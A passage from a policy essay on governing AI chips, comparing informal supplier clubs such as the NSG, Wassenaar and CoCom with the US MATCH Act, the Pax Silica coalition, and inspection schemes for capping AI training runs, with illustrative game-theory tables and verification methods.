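These revisions are mixed evidence of adaptability, whether or not they slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Each one followed a failure, and the last took as long as SALT II. The most likely reason is that 46 governments had to agree in 2011, including both sellers and hopeful buyers of enrichment plants, up from fifteen in 1977 and the group's original seven. If so, the record favours informality for small groups with similar interests, which broadly helps the case for informal chip controls.

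### Lithography controls without a treaty

EUV machines were already on Wassenaar's dual-use list when SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, ordered one from ASML in 2018, so the sale needed a Dutch licence, which the government granted. American officials then spent months urging Dutch ministers to stop the delivery. The licence expired at the end of June 2019, the government did not renew it, and the machine never shipped. The Dutch government announced no change of policy and signed no agreement with the United States.

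In the second case, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips on 7 October 2022. American toolmakers lost orders that Dutch and Japanese firms could still fill. The three countries could not agree matching controls through Wassenaar, because Russia would have had to consent. American, Dutch and Japanese officials instead negotiated privately and reached an understanding in late January 2023. None of the three governments published its text.

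The Dutch and Japanese governments did publish national regulations. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament on 8 March that the government would require licences for the more advanced DUV machines. Japan proposed controls on 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment on 31 March and brought them into force on 23 July. The Dutch rule took effect on 1 September. Neither government named China as the target. The last of the new rules took effect about seven months after the understanding. The United States had taken twice as long to put Wassenaar's 2021 changes into its own regulations.

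Defenders can build their main argument about chips on these cases:

1. The few governments that control advanced chipmaking equipment have a common reason to withhold it.
2. Each already has a licensing system that can carry out a refusal.
3. In 2019 and 2023 they agreed on what to refuse, in private and within months.

Therefore a treaty would add delay and publicity without adding refusals.

The third premise is the weak point. The 2019 refusal involved one supplier, one machine and one customer, so it was closer to successful lobbying than to coordination. In 2023 the three lists did not match. An American rule of October 2023 covered certain older ASML machines that the Dutch list had left out, and the Dutch government did not take over their licensing until September 2024. Chinese chipmakers also bought heavily in the months before the Dutch rule took effect. And the understanding may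 have been less voluntary than it seemed. America's partners knew that it could invoke the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Secrecy can also hide allies' cooperation from legislators, as Lipson illustrates with CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc. West European governments agreed to take part but insisted on silence, because the embargo was unpopular at home. The US Congress, unaware that they were cooperating, passed a law in 1951 to cut off aid to allies that did not take part. The 2023 understanding carries the same risk, since legislators cannot tell whether a partner is breaking terms they have never seen. Discretion also did not protect the partners from retaliation. Beijing announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, within days of the Dutch rule's publication.

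### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition meant to secure the supply chains for AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed its founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel (VOA, 2026). By August 2026 about two dozen countries had joined, according to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose…* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers minerals and AI models as well as chips. It encourages members to coordinate their export controls but is not binding.

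On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The full text, which Tulsa Today reprinted, contains two shared definitions and a plan for further work.

The first definition covers "sensitive technologies" for AI. (The text calls AI "super intelligence", with a footnote for participants who prefer the older term.) These are goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains. To qualify, a technology must be one that would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage over the participants", or one whose misuse or unauthorised transfer could seriously endanger the participants' security. The second definition covers critical infrastructure such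 as ports, energy systems and communications networks. The signatories affirm that protecting both is "a shared endeavor" and that cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" is important. They also resolve to set up working groups, for which the announcement proposes five subjects:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation
- safe harbours and security hubs for supply chains
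- AI security and resilience

None of the five is export licensing, though the third or fifth could include it. The declaration contains no control list and no performance threshold for chips. Its signatories have no duty to require or refuse licences, report refusals, or consult before selling what another signatory has refused to sell. The declaration sets no deadlines, provides for no secretariat or review, and does not define "hostile actors". The word "respective" lets each government keep the policy it already had. The declaration is softer than any of the clubs on Abbott and colleagues' three measures, since the clubs at least have precise lists.

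The list of signatories also has gaps. Five governments together have jurisdiction over nearly all advanced chips and equipment outside China, and two of them, the Netherlands and Taiwan, did not sign. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed, but they are mainly buyers.

### The charge that suppliers form a cartel

Hibbs writes that many states without nuclear weapons have called the NSG a cartel because its limited membership decides who may buy. India had particular reason to complain, since the 1992 safeguards condition shut it out of most nuclear trade and the United States, citing missile controls, imposed sanctions over its large space rocket. Indian officials came to speak of "technology denial regimes". China's objection to supplier controls now extends to AI. The day after the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said,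 in VOA's paraphrase, that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

Defenders argue on economic grounds that the clubs are not cartels. A cartel restricts sales to raise prices, whereas the clubs' participants give up sales to particular buyers and gain nothing on the rest. A state can also qualify to buy reactors by accepting full-scope safeguards, and in 2012 the participants added a paragraph to the NSG guidelines supporting access to nuclear fuel for peaceful uses, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *The History of the NSG*.

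Outsiders can also join a regime or adopt its rules without anyone amending a treaty. The missile regime recognises Estonia, Latvia and Kazakhstan as "adherents", which apply its rules without being members, and China and Israel have unilaterally declared themselves adherents. India joined the regime after Italy lifted a block it had imposed because of an unrelated dispute about two arrested Italian servicemen. India, one of the two leading complainants, has now also signed the San Francisco Declaration.

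The most important reply to the complaint that informal clubs exclude buyers is that a binding treaty among the same suppliers would exclude the same buyers, who would resent it just as much. The complaint is about membership, so it counts against informal clubs only if a binding alternative would admit the buyers.

That last reply seems logically right to me, but the others are much less convincing for chips than for reactors. Chip controls have no equivalent of accepting safeguards, so a Chinese firm that wants an EUV machine has no condition it could meet. China's complaint is also harder to dismiss because Pax Silica's definition of sensitive technology includes economic leverage, a commercial ground that the nuclear and missile clubs have never claimed. Even for reactors, it's difficult to tell excluded states that the rules are impartial. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from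 the safeguards condition, after the United States had put pressure on several doubtful governments. Washington had first considered tying the exemption to criteria that any state might meet, but the United States, France and Russia, all hoping to sell India reactors, then insisted on an exception for India alone.

### The charge that declarations coordinate nothing

The other objection is that a text with no control list and no licensing duty changes nobody's behaviour. Verdier's *The Dilemma of Informal Governance* gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Some governments sincerely want to cooperate, others will defect whenever it benefits them, and it is hard to tell which are which. Formal bargaining helps to separate them, because a government that intends to cheat is less willing to go through long negotiations and a fight over ratification. Informal arrangements are attractive because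 they avoid these burdens, but this also means they reveal less about which governments intend to cooperate.

Pax Silica ran into this problem within its first year. Kazakhstan, which has large reserves of minerals used in advanced chips, joined in June 2026 and then joined a rival Chinese framework on AI. In August, Stanciuc reports, Reuters obtained a draft American letter to 35 governments that had signed a related statement on AI. The letter described the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment and "not merely a membership subscription", and warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft suggests that Washington had learned little about the signatories from the fact that they signed.

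Defenders of informal coordination answer that a club can agree on a control list after it forms. The nuclear suppliers met in London for two years before they agreed on guidelines, and a working group could do the same for chips. This precedent is weaker than it appears, because the suppliers started with a finished list from the Zangger Committee and dealt only with export controls. Pax Silica's signatories could also borrow a list, most obviously Wassenaar's, but they haven't agreed to.

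A better answer is that governments can send costly signals through their own regulations. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking equipment in 2023, they publicly gave up sales by some of their most valuable companies and risked Chinese retaliation. Verdier's sincere cooperator could learn more from those two regulations than from most treaty signatures. This reply defends informal coordination well, but it does not defend the declaration. The declaration's text would not stop one signatory from selling a machine that another had refused to sell, or require it to consult anyone first, as a government in the NSG must.

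## The view that allied chip controls need binding law

Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials, the main American toolmakers, may not service machines in China's advanced chip plants. The Dutch and Japanese governments allow their own toolmakers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, to do so. This difference remains despite the 2023 understanding on chipmaking equipment. People who want binding law for chip controls cite cases like this to argue that governments aligning voluntarily stop when alignment gets expensive, and that China then buys whatever they leave uncontrolled.

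### What China can still buy

Servicing matters because these machines need constant attention. Toolmakers keep full-time staff inside their customers' plants to calibrate equipment and swap worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a newsletter article about the main bill on the subject. ASML can still provide parts and engineers for scanners already installed in Chinese plants, even if it can no longer sell those scanners there. ChinaTalk says servicing in China brings in up to a quarter of a company's total income, so the American firms are giving up a lot of money.

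The other half of the complaint is about sales of new machines. Chinese buyers accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. An investigation led by John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, found that five American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned firms in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. Those totals are limited evidence for a new law, because some of the five suppliers are American, some of the goods were never restricted, and some of the buying was stockpiling ahead of new rules. Servicing is better evidence, because one government forbids what two others permit.

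The gap also puts the stricter control at risk. American toolmakers can truthfully tell Washington that the sales they give up go to foreign rivals, and the easiest remedy is to loosen the American rule.

### CoCom's veto

One remedy is a new allied regime modelled on CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom began work in Paris in 1950 and closed in 1994, by which time its members were every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They kept common lists of arms, nuclear items and industrial goods that they would not sell to communist states without the committee's consent.

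If a Dutch firm in the 1970s wanted to sell a listed machine tool to Poland and the Dutch government favoured the sale, the government asked the committee for an exception. The other delegates reviewed each such export individually, and any of them could block it. For less sensitive items on the list, a government could approve the sale itself and notify the others. The veto prevented undercutting far more thoroughly than today's clubs do, because a single refusal in CoCom bound every member, whereas one Wassenaar participant can make a sale that another has refused. Washington used its veto heavily, and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it refused for most of the 1980s to agree to any exceptions for the Soviet Union.

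CoCom had no treaty, though, so it is an awkward model for the argument that controls need binding law. Members accepted the veto as a political commitment, and each carried it out through its own licensing system. In Vabulas and Snidal's terms, they pooled their decisions without delegating any. CoCom was much stricter than today's clubs but no more legally binding. Unlike them, it had a common adversary, with which its members traded little.

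Even the veto worked only on sales that governments knew about. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese firm, sold computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard. The machines could shape quieter submarine propellers, but the firm had described them to Japanese officials as a simpler model that needed no approval from CoCom. After the sale came to light in 1987, Japan tightened its law, and the US Congress barred Toshiba Machine's products from the American market for three years.

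Kevin Wolf, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, and Emily Weinstein, then a researcher at Georgetown University, proposed a successor regime of like-minded suppliers in 2022. A version for chips could be small and cover servicing as well as sales. Under CoCom's rule, which let any member block another's exports, ASML would lose its Chinese repair work if Tokyo or Washington objected. The veto would also apply to American exports. In late 2025 the Trump administration cleared sales to China of the H200, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Any ally could have blocked those sales under CoCom's rule, and an American president seems very unlikely to accept that constraint.

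### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they missed it, the act would apply American controls to their exports without their agreement.

It targets certain machines and certain buyers. The machines could not go to any buyer in China without a licence, which officials would normally refuse. They include DUV immersion scanners, which print through a thin layer of water and are the best lithography machines that China can still buy. Advanced plants and listed Chinese companies, including SMIC and the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC, could not receive a much wider range of equipment or have it serviced. Servicing covers repair, calibration, software updates, training and remote advice.

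The ban on sales to the whole country exempts existing plants that foreign companies own and run, such as those of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that supporters want controls to cover whole companies because a firm could otherwise buy equipment for an older plant and move it to a more advanced one.

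The table shows the differences between the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text that its sponsor offered in committee, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) as introduced.

| | House substitute | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 240 days | 150 days |
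| Possible extension | One, of up to 60 days | One, of up to 90 days |
| When American controls follow | Unless officials certify that every allied supplier has aligned | If officials certify that an ally has not aligned, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security |
| Machines covered at a minimum | Three existing US control categories, and equipment that the US or an ally already presumes it will not license | All DUV immersion scanners, certain etching and deposition tools, and equipment that already needs a licence |
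| Companies covered by name or by reference | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US rules already restrict them | Those three, plus Hua Hong and Huawei |
| Expiry | After five years | None |

The House and Senate versions now differ in substance, although ChinaTalk calls them identical. The House version gives allies more time but makes the outcome more automatic, because an administration that did nothing would still have to impose the controls. Under the Senate version, officials must first make three findings, and a reluctant administration could argue for months over whether it had exhausted diplomacy. The House also forbids officials to use the extension to accept allied rules that are weaker than the American ones. Under both versions, Washington may lift its controls on an ally that aligns, but must restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened its rules.

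### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The penalty for allies that miss the deadline depends largely on the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to claim authority over some foreign-made goods. Here is how American officials would apply the rule, and the bills' related test of American content, to an immersion scanner that ASML has built in the Netherlands for a Chinese chipmaker.

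1. They look at where the machine comes from. A Dutch firm assembled it on Dutch soil, so the ordinary rules on goods leaving the United States do not apply.
2. They look at American parts. A foreign product bound for China normally falls under American law if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. An ASML scanner can fall below that line. Both bills cut the figure to zero, so a single controlled part would be enough.
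3. They look at how the machine, or anything in it, was made. A foreign product can count as the "direct product" of American technology if somebody made it with American software or know-how, or in a plant whose main equipment came from such technology. The bills also cover any machine containing chips that somebody presumably designed or made this way. Almost every chip qualifies, and a scanner is full of chips.
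4. They check the destination and the buyer. The rule applies only to the countries, companies and uses that the regulations specify, which here means China and the plants the Act covers.
5. If the machine meets these tests, ASML needs an American licence as well as a Dutch one, and the Commerce Department refuses it.

If ASML shipped anyway, Washington could fine it, seize assets or cut it off from American technology. The last sanction is the most serious because Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, makes light sources for its scanners. The House text would require the Commerce Department to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, setting out their new obligations and the penalties.

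The first Trump administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, and in December 2024 the Commerce Department extended it to chipmaking equipment but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan. The MATCH Act would require the department to withdraw that kind of exemption from any ally that failed to align its controls with American ones. Omroep Brabant's *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen* explains that the Act would not overrule Dutch law. The Dutch government could still grant ASML a licence, but ASML could not safely use it.

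### Where the bill stands

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026 (BillTrack50). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In the Senate, sponsors offered the MATCH Act as Amendment 6585, with the 150-day deadline. On 12 November three Republican House committee chairmen called for Congress to pass it in the defence bill.

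Its prospects improved because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. Republican leaders in both chambers had already spoken in favour of new limits. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures pass at up to 65 per cent. His estimate covers several bills, and he is not a neutral forecaster.

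In early December 2026 Congress had not yet decided whether to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. The Hindustan Times article gives the allies' deadline as eight months, the House's figure. The White House had reportedly asked congressional staff to limit the Act to equipment for advanced chips. A late removal would have a precedent, since a bill giving American buyers priority for AI chips was dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Huang met President Trump.

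### A treaty and a statute bind different people

The MATCH Act and a treaty would both replace discretion with law, but they would bind different parties. If the Netherlands and the United States ratified a treaty on chip technology, each could hold the other to it, and the United States would have to answer for its H200 sales. The MATCH Act would bind American officials and, through the foreign direct product rule, foreign companies. It would give the Dutch and Japanese governments no legal duties or rights.

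On Abbott and colleagues' scale, the Act would score high on obligation inside the United States but zero between the allies. It would add no delegation in their sense, because American officials would judge whether an ally's rules had the same practical effect as their own, and no neutral body would hear appeals. The House text also keeps the provision of existing export law that keeps most such decisions out of the courts.

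A statute would be easier to enact than a treaty. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the US Senate and ratification abroad. Taiwan makes most of the chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state that could sign a treaty. The MATCH Act needs only the approval of Congress and the president.

The Act would also constrain the United States. ChinaTalk notes that Washington has made no substantive update to its chip controls since December 2024 and has considered weakening them. The Business Times argues that a statute would stop a future president from trading the controls away. An ally that gives up sales to China at America's request ought to welcome that, because otherwise Washington might reverse the policy at the next summit. But the Act would constrain Washington only on equipment. AI chips fall under separate bills, so the United States could still sell China the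 chips while the Act stopped Europeans from selling or servicing the machines. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, has said of this double standard, "It's not right, it doesn't make any sense."

### Sovereignty

The Dutch government objects mainly to the MATCH Act's extraterritorial reach. "Each country is responsible for its own national security policy," a foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico, adding that extraterritorial measures were unacceptable between partners (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*, 2026). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told the Dutch parliament that no other country would dictate Dutch policy, according to IBC World News' *Netherlands opposes US chip export control bill*. Germany and the European Union have objected too. The EU could go further, because a 1996 regulation forbids European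 firms to comply with certain American sanctions laws. If the EU added the MATCH Act to those laws, ASML would have to break either American or EU law.

The sponsors can reply that the bills put diplomacy first. Both require officials to start negotiating on the day of enactment, and both accept allied rules that differ in form but have the same practical effect. On this view, allies keep their own laws and licensing offices, and the bills affect only technology with an American connection.

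This answer is good only on form, because the Dutch parliament could choose the wording of its rules but not what they achieved. The strength of the American connection also varies. Washington has a fair claim to control where a light source made in California ends up, but a much weaker claim over a whole Dutch machine on the basis of one chip inside it, made in Taiwan on American equipment. The zero threshold treats the two cases alike.

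### Time and a shared threat

James Lewis, a former American diplomat who worked on export controls, raises a difficulty for any new regime, whether or not a statute pushes allies towards it. He points out that the Wassenaar Arrangement took almost three years to negotiate and rested on a threat that the governments shared. Similarly, the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues in a passage that Freedom Bunker reproduces that the MATCH Act needs allies with a common view of security, but Europe's main security problem is Russia, and Europeans suspect that Washington is accommodating Moscow.

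The point about time seems the weaker of the two. Wassenaar had many founders, and they had to replace an embargo with something nobody had yet defined. A few chip suppliers would have a much narrower job, and in 2023 three of them reached an understanding within months of the first American rules. Supporters of the Act could add that the allies have in effect had three years. Washington adopted stricter rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to catch up, and ASML still services its machines in China.

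The point about a shared threat is harder to answer. CoCom's members accepted the veto because they feared the Soviet Union, and they still argued about what to sell it. A deadline can make a government change its regulations but not share Washington's view of China. Dutch officials would still check the applications, even if they thought the controls were mistaken.

### Who pays

The scholar Sojun Park argues that allies must be compensated because export controls cost some suppliers more than others. Suppose a joint refusal to sell works only if the United States and the Netherlands both take part. Measured in the same unit, success is worth 10 to the Americans and 2 to the Dutch, who worry less about China. The lost sales cost American firms 3 and Dutch firms 4. Together the two countries gain 12 and lose 7, so the refusal is worthwhile overall. But the Dutch lose 2 by joining, so they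 will not join voluntarily.

Any American payment between 2 and 7 would leave both countries better off than if there were no joint refusal. The payment could be in a form other than cash, such as research funding or orders for Dutch machines. A penalty of more than 2 for staying out would also bring the Dutch in, and Washington would pay nothing if they gave way. But the Dutch would end up 2 worse off and would have a standing reason to look for a way out.

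The costs of controls are hard to measure, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate them. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron depend on China even more. CoCom dealt with uneven costs partly through American aid to Western Europe and the threat to withdraw it.

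The sponsors have two replies. The first is in the Senate bill, which acknowledges the problem and describes a diplomatic agreement that uses "positive incentives" as the most sustainable path, but provides no money for them. Officials would have to brief Congress on possible incentives within 90 days, and the House text calls for a similar assessment within 120. The second reply is that the costs are already uneven and fall on American toolmakers. Moolenaar speaks of a "level playing field". That is a fair complaint about servicing, but it does much less to justify a ban on sales of immersion scanners, because no American firm makes them and the loss would fall almost entirely on ASML and Nikon.

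### Whether coercion uses up goodwill

Critics also say that threats damage the voluntary cooperation that any control depends on. The United States can claim jurisdiction over a scanner in the Netherlands, but it needs Dutch customs officers, licensing files and intelligence to find out where the scanner went. Dutch ministers are already resisting. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his government was focused on stopping the Act. Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

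*Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the pro-Trump newsletter Amuse on X, makes the bargaining argument in more detail. In its example, Jetten offers to stop servicing the best Dutch scanners at several Chinese plants immediately, share intelligence and let Washington verify compliance, in return for case-by-case licences for some older factories. A president might reasonably prefer that to a broader ban that took longer to work, but under the Act he could accept it only if it met the test of equivalent effect. The newsletter concludes that a fixed deadline strengthens the threat but weakens every offer that depends on the president's discretion.

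Sponsors can answer that discretion has already been tried, and that an ally with no deadline has little reason to make such an offer. Past pressure gives some support to each side. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American controls on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries and to European firms using American technology under licence. Britain and France told firms to deliver regardless, and he lifted the measure in November. The coercion failed, but it did not wreck CoCom, whose members agreed new controls on computers in 1984.

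The recent Dutch case went better for Washington. When the United States began licensing certain older ASML scanners itself, the Dutch government took over the licensing within a year, without a statute or an open quarrel. But the Dutch had agreed only to require licences, whereas the MATCH Act would have them refuse nearly all licences and end servicing, so the same method might not work again.

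Much also depends on whether allies expect Washington to carry out the threat. Sjoerdsma has said that if the Act passes, his government will ask the administration not to enforce it. According to ChinaTalk, the administration would probably do only the minimum. If the Dutch expect that too, they have little reason to align before the deadline, and they would still resent the law.

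## The view that limits on computing need inspectors

Supplier controls restrict only what outsiders can buy, so the MATCH Act or a revived CoCom would leave every American laboratory free to train models of any size. Similarly, MTCR partners build whatever missiles they want, and Wassenaar participants equip their own armies with the goods on the list. Some researchers want a different kind of limit, with the United States and China both capping their largest training runs, the weeks or months of computing that produce a new AI model. They argue that a cap needs inspectors because neither government would trust the other to comply.

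### Denial to outsiders and mutual restraint

Denial means that suppliers withhold a good from somebody who wants it, which requires Dutch and Japanese agreement but not China's. A cap on training is a form of mutual restraint, in which rivals each give up something they are able to do, so China has to sign it and the Netherlands matters much less.

Denying chips to a country is also less effective when it stops buying them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they were trying to build their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thinks they are many years behind. But a country with slower chips can still do a large training run by using more of them for longer.

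The NSG came closest to combining export denials with verification, but its rules require inspections only of the buyer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a stricter arrangement for chips, in which members would share a list of restricted countries and exporters would in effect need a licence from an international authority. No club has agreed to delegate that much authority. According to the paper, even this agreement would be difficult to sustain if a member later decided to break it.

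The two policies can also conflict. Chips made in China do not appear in Nvidia's sales records, so inspectors would have to count chips at every additional Chinese factory that denial encourages.

### Why an unchecked cap would fail

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to a cap but cannot check each other's compliance. The table gives the value of each outcome, first to the United States and then to China. All figures in this example are illustrative.

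| | China keeps the cap | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the cap** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US cheats** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments prefer a cap that holds (6 each) to an open race (2 each). But if China keeps the cap, the United States gets 8 by cheating and 6 by complying. If China cheats, the United States gets 2 by cheating as well and 0 by complying. The United States does better by cheating in either case, and the same is true for China, so both cheat and end up with 2 each. Fear of being the only one to comply is enough to cause this, even if neither government is greedy.

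Now add inspectors who have a probability *p* of catching a secret training run before it pays off. Suppose a cheater who is caught gets 1, because the other side imposes sanctions and restarts its own training. If China keeps the cap, an American cheater can expect

8 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 8 − 7*p*

Compliance is worth 6, so cheating is the worse choice once *p* is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. This threshold is fairly low, since monthly inspections that each had an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the run would together pass it in the fourth month.

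Here is the same table with *p* at 50 per cent, assuming that a government which catches its rival in time gets 2.

| | China keeps the cap | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps the cap** | 6, 6 | 1, 4.5 |
| **US cheats** | 4.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each government now does best by complying if it expects the other to comply. If it expects the other to cheat, it still does best by cheating, which gives it a payoff of 2 rather than 1. Inspection makes the cap workable, but the two sides still need some confidence in each other at the start.

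The result depends heavily on what a secret run is worth. If it would give the cheater a decisive lead, worth 30 instead of 8, inspectors would need an 83 per cent chance of catching it. So people who expect AI to give its owner dominance over everyone else have to demand highly reliable inspection. If both governments believed that a secret run would probably produce a system nobody could control, cheating might be worth less than 6, and they would hardly need inspectors.

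Inspectors can't help if a government would rather race than accept a cap, and at the moment both the United States and China seem to prefer the race. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, rejected American executives' calls for a slowdown at a Hong Kong conference, saying "Development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao advises the government but doesn't speak for it, and other speakers at the conference saw room for cooperation on safety.

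### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, proposes terms for a treaty. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would form an executive council, which other states could join later, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. Training is measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations that chips perform.

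- The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The technical body would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.
- The parties would restrict research into better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing, and research that would undermine the checking.
- Checkers would use interviews and whistleblowers as well as technical means.
- Members would put pressure on violators through sanctions, visa bans and similar measures.

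Outside estimates put the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty would forbid any new model that needed more than a twentieth of that. The parties could change the thresholds after the treaty took effect.

A low threshold is also hard to police. Take a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Assume that training uses 40 per cent of that speed and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

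| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 4.5 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 450 kilowatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |

A 45-megawatt site needs a substation and extensive cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The 320 chips would fit in a room of an ordinary office building. The smallest monitored run would need less than one standard eight-chip server. A treaty with these thresholds therefore depends on knowing where almost every chip is. The United States and China could check a much higher cap more easily, but it would permit much more of the training that the drafters want to stop.

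### What checkers could and could not see

The obvious starting point is a chip registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one in which chip owners and data-centre operators tell a central regulator which chips they have and where, and every sale updates the entry. The regulator could then spot a batch that left one owner and never reached the next, but not chips that nobody had entered, such as those from an undeclared factory. Companies routinely keep records of this kind, though no registry shared by rival governments exists.

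On-site inspection would test the registry. Each government would declare its data centres, and inspectors would visit, count the chips and compare serial numbers. They could find missing or extra chips but not undeclared sites, and a count would not show what the chips had computed before the visit. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out first, so visits have to be random or at very short notice. That seems plainly right. Counting chips takes no new technology, but a government would have to let a rival's inspectors into its data centres.

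Governments can also require developers to report large training runs, as the European Union's AI Act already does for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators can use these reports to see what honest firms are doing, and can punish false ones. But reporting does not reveal a run that a government is itself hiding, which is the case that matters between rival governments.

To catch that, checkers would need evidence of what the chips computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) groups the methods for getting it into six layers, some built into the chip, some attached outside it and some dependent on people. The table describes five of these methods. The weaknesses in the last column follow from how each method works.

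| Method | What checkers would examine | What could get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Signed records, produced by the chip, of what it ran | Chips with broken security features, or with none |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, which is heavy in large training runs | Training designed to look like other work |
| Power and other analogue sensors | Electricity use, as a sign of how much computing took place | The purpose of the computing |
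| Partial re-execution | A sample of the declared work, rerun to see whether the results match | Work that the operator never declared |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from engineers and other staff | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

An operator would have to fool several of these at once, which is much harder than fooling one. But engineers have yet to build many of the devices or test them against a determined cheat, and the paper has a chapter on open problems. The mature methods can count chips, while the methods that could show what the chips are doing are mostly still being researched.

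### The Chip Security Act

Location verification is the closest of these methods to becoming law. In one form, a server at a known place pings a chip with a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 200 kilometres. If a chip licensed for export to Singapore were really in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can slow the reply down, but that only makes the chip look farther away. To make it look closer, somebody would have to extract the key or relay the messages faster than fibre allows.

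Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers diverting exported chips to China. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to tell the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). Location pings are one way to comply, but the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, also counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a security mechanism. Rehman reads it as letting the Commerce Department choose which mechanism to require. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and would have to do so only "to the maximum extent practicable". A weak administration could satisfy the law with announced visits and company paperwork.

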